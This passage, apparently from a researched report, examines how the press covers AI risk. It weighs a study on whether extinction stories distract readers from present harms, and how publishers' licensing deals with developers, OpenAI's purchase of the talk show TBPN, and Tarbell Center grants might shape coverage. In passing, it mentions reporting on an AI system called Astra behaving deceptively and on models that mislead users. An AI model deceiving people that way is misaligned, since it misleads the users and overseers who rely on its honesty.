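| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted readers from immediate harms, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. That fall deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, but it may well have been due to chance, because more people answered the same question in the third study and the rating rose slightly. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

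Hoes, in a summary by the University of Zurich, concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the study as showing that the claim of distraction is false. The experiments cannot support that conclusion, because participants saw five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years. Participants could also give every danger a high score, but legislators have limited time and must choose which dangers to address.

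The study has a more important gap for anyone interested in the press. Its published comparison is between people who read about extinction and people who read nothing, but the critics worry that extinction stories replace stories about biased software or lost jobs. Readers who never see those other stories lose something even if the extinction stories don't change their opinions. Editors decide whether that replacement happens, and Hoes and Gilardi studied readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar point, that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

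Evidence on whether newsrooms dropped other stories to cover extinction is indirect. Existential risk was a small part of the coverage that Allaham's team examined, so stories about it did not crowd out everything else. They could still have displaced some stories at particular times, such as the weeks after the extinction statement. But total coverage of AI was growing so fast after ChatGPT that editors could add stories about extinction without dropping others.

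After the 2023 warnings, officials also differed in which AI risks they addressed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme dangers, while the British government's summit at Bletchley Park a few days later concentrated on the extreme ones.

### Payments from developers to publishers

Another possible explanation for how outlets treat AI risk is money. A publisher that earns income from a developer might go easier on it, whatever the developer says about danger. Licensing deals let a developer use a publisher's articles in exchange for payment or technology. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) describes OpenAI's deal with the Financial Times, which lets OpenAI train models on the newspaper's articles, including paywalled ones, and lets ChatGPT answer questions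 with summaries of the articles and links to them.

News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in the same weeks. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Axios, it said it was working with nearly 20 media organisations, which together ran more than 160 outlets. It was also paying for Axios to open newsrooms in four cities. Meta has also agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, according to Press Gazette.

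Publishers that refuse such deals and sue OpenAI instead have a financial reason to portray it as reckless, just as licensed publishers have a reason to cover it kindly. Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech's AI licensing deals* counted 18 publishers with OpenAI licences and 13 lawsuits by publishers. The New York Times leads the claims against OpenAI.

No published study appears to have measured whether a licence or a lawsuit changed an outlet's coverage of AI risk. Simply comparing the Times with the Journal would mislead, because Vicsek and colleagues found that the Journal was already more positive in 2021 and 2022, before News Corp's deal with OpenAI and the Times's lawsuit. A researcher would have to measure how much each newspaper's coverage changed after its deal or lawsuit, and subtract the change at outlets that had neither.

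The anecdotes do not suggest that licences silence journalists. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes Damon Beres of The Atlantic, who called the magazine's agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and Bryan Walsh of Vox, who compared the deals with publishers' earlier misplaced hopes in Facebook and search engines. The Journal reported on Astra's deceptive behaviour despite its owner's licence, although OpenAI had supplied that story. Open complaints are also easier to notice than an investigation an editor quietly dropped, which nobody outside the newsroom would know about.

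OpenAI also gives money and tools to journalism. In July 2026 it renewed a $5 million commitment to the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Its programme with the Lenfest Institute has provided grants, engineers and AI credits to publishers including the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would also work with the journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. Most of this support helps newsrooms use AI and does not pay for reporting about it. Any effect on coverage would most likely be gradual, as reporters get to know the company's products and staff well, and would be very hard to detect.

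### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live daily talk show about technology and business hosted by the entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays. Its guests have included Altman and the heads of Meta and Microsoft. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) puts the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and says that OpenAI wants more influence in changing a story about AI that has turned negative.

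When OpenAI acquired the tech talk show TBPN, it promised that the show would continue to choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions (OpenAI, 2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI placed the show in its strategy organisation, under its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and said that the show's team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the programme. Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more independent people understood it to be. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company.

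Martin Peers of the technology site The Information called the promise of independence irrelevant because nobody could imagine TBPN producing a hard-hitting report on OpenAI, according to the local American station KQ2. The show earned $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected $30 million in 2026, but it is closing its advertising business under OpenAI, The Indian Express reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. That frees the show from sponsors but makes it far more dependent on OpenAI.

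Nobody seems to have compared the show's treatment of AI risk before and after the sale. A comparison might find little difference, since the show was already friendly to the industry. The purchase is better evidence of OpenAI's own view of public fear. A company that thought alarm was good for business would have less reason to spend so much to make the conversation more positive. OpenAI might still want people to fear AI's power while trusting OpenAI with it, as Kherroubi Garcia's argument implies.

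### The Tarbell Center's grants for AI reporting

Other money comes from people who are worried about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for months at a time and gives grants for individual stories. Its fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in donations to the centre. Of that, 89% came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

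The funding became a public issue after NBC News published a Tarbell fellow's story reporting that OpenAI had issued legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was among Tarbell's donors. OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself, and NBC added a disclosure. The institute's recorded donations come to $150,000, less than 1% of Tarbell's total, but NBC's readers still had good reason to know about the connection.

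Conservative critics allege a broader bias towards alarm. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls Tarbell an influence operation, and much of the article is invective. Its best argument is that Tarbell exercises editorial power by choosing which proposals to fund, even if it never interferes with the text of a story. Judges make those choices, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Dossier also says that Tarbell's criteria steer applicants towards stories about corporate wrongdoing and dangerous capabilities.

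Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy. People at several of the host organisations confirmed that their own editors supervised the fellows. Transformer, the AI publication that Tarbell owns or runs as publisher, makes a similar promise in its *Editorial standards and ethics* and commits to disclosing when it reports on its funders. These rules address the accusation that donors dictate stories, but Dossier's point about selection would hold even if everyone followed them.

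The work Tarbell supports looks critical of the industry but not especially focused on extinction. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, lists the six subjects of a recent round: leading AI companies, policy and politics, explanatory journalism, governments and militaries, jobs, and China. The list does not include extreme risk by name, or AI's benefits to fields such as medicine or science. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objects to fellows' stories about models that mislead their users, but also to stories about cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres, the present harms that extinction warnings supposedly hide. Tani adds that some fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic.

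The story grants were small in total until recently. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts the centre's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. At Dossier's average of $7,600 an article, that would pay for about 53 articles. National outlets published tens of thousands of articles about AI in the same period. Fellows probably matter more, because each can write many stories and a single scoop can lead other outlets to cover the subject.

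The new fund is much larger. Tani (2026) broke the news in October in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Abu-Fadel reports that the first recipient is *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, which will get $480,000. Another $250,000 will go to an NPR desk that covers politics, money and power. Tarbell says it will keep donors out of its own work and won't involve itself in the work of the newsrooms it funds. Kevin Roose, who hosts the podcast with Casey Newton, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton before.

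None of the critics shows that an outlet's coverage became more alarmed after it took Tarbell's money. Newsrooms that want more reporting on AI's dangers are more likely to apply, so a difference between funded and unfunded outlets would not show that the money caused it. A fairer test would compare the later coverage of applicants that Tarbell's judges scored just above and just below the cut-off. Even a clear effect would not rule out influence by developers, because Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic.
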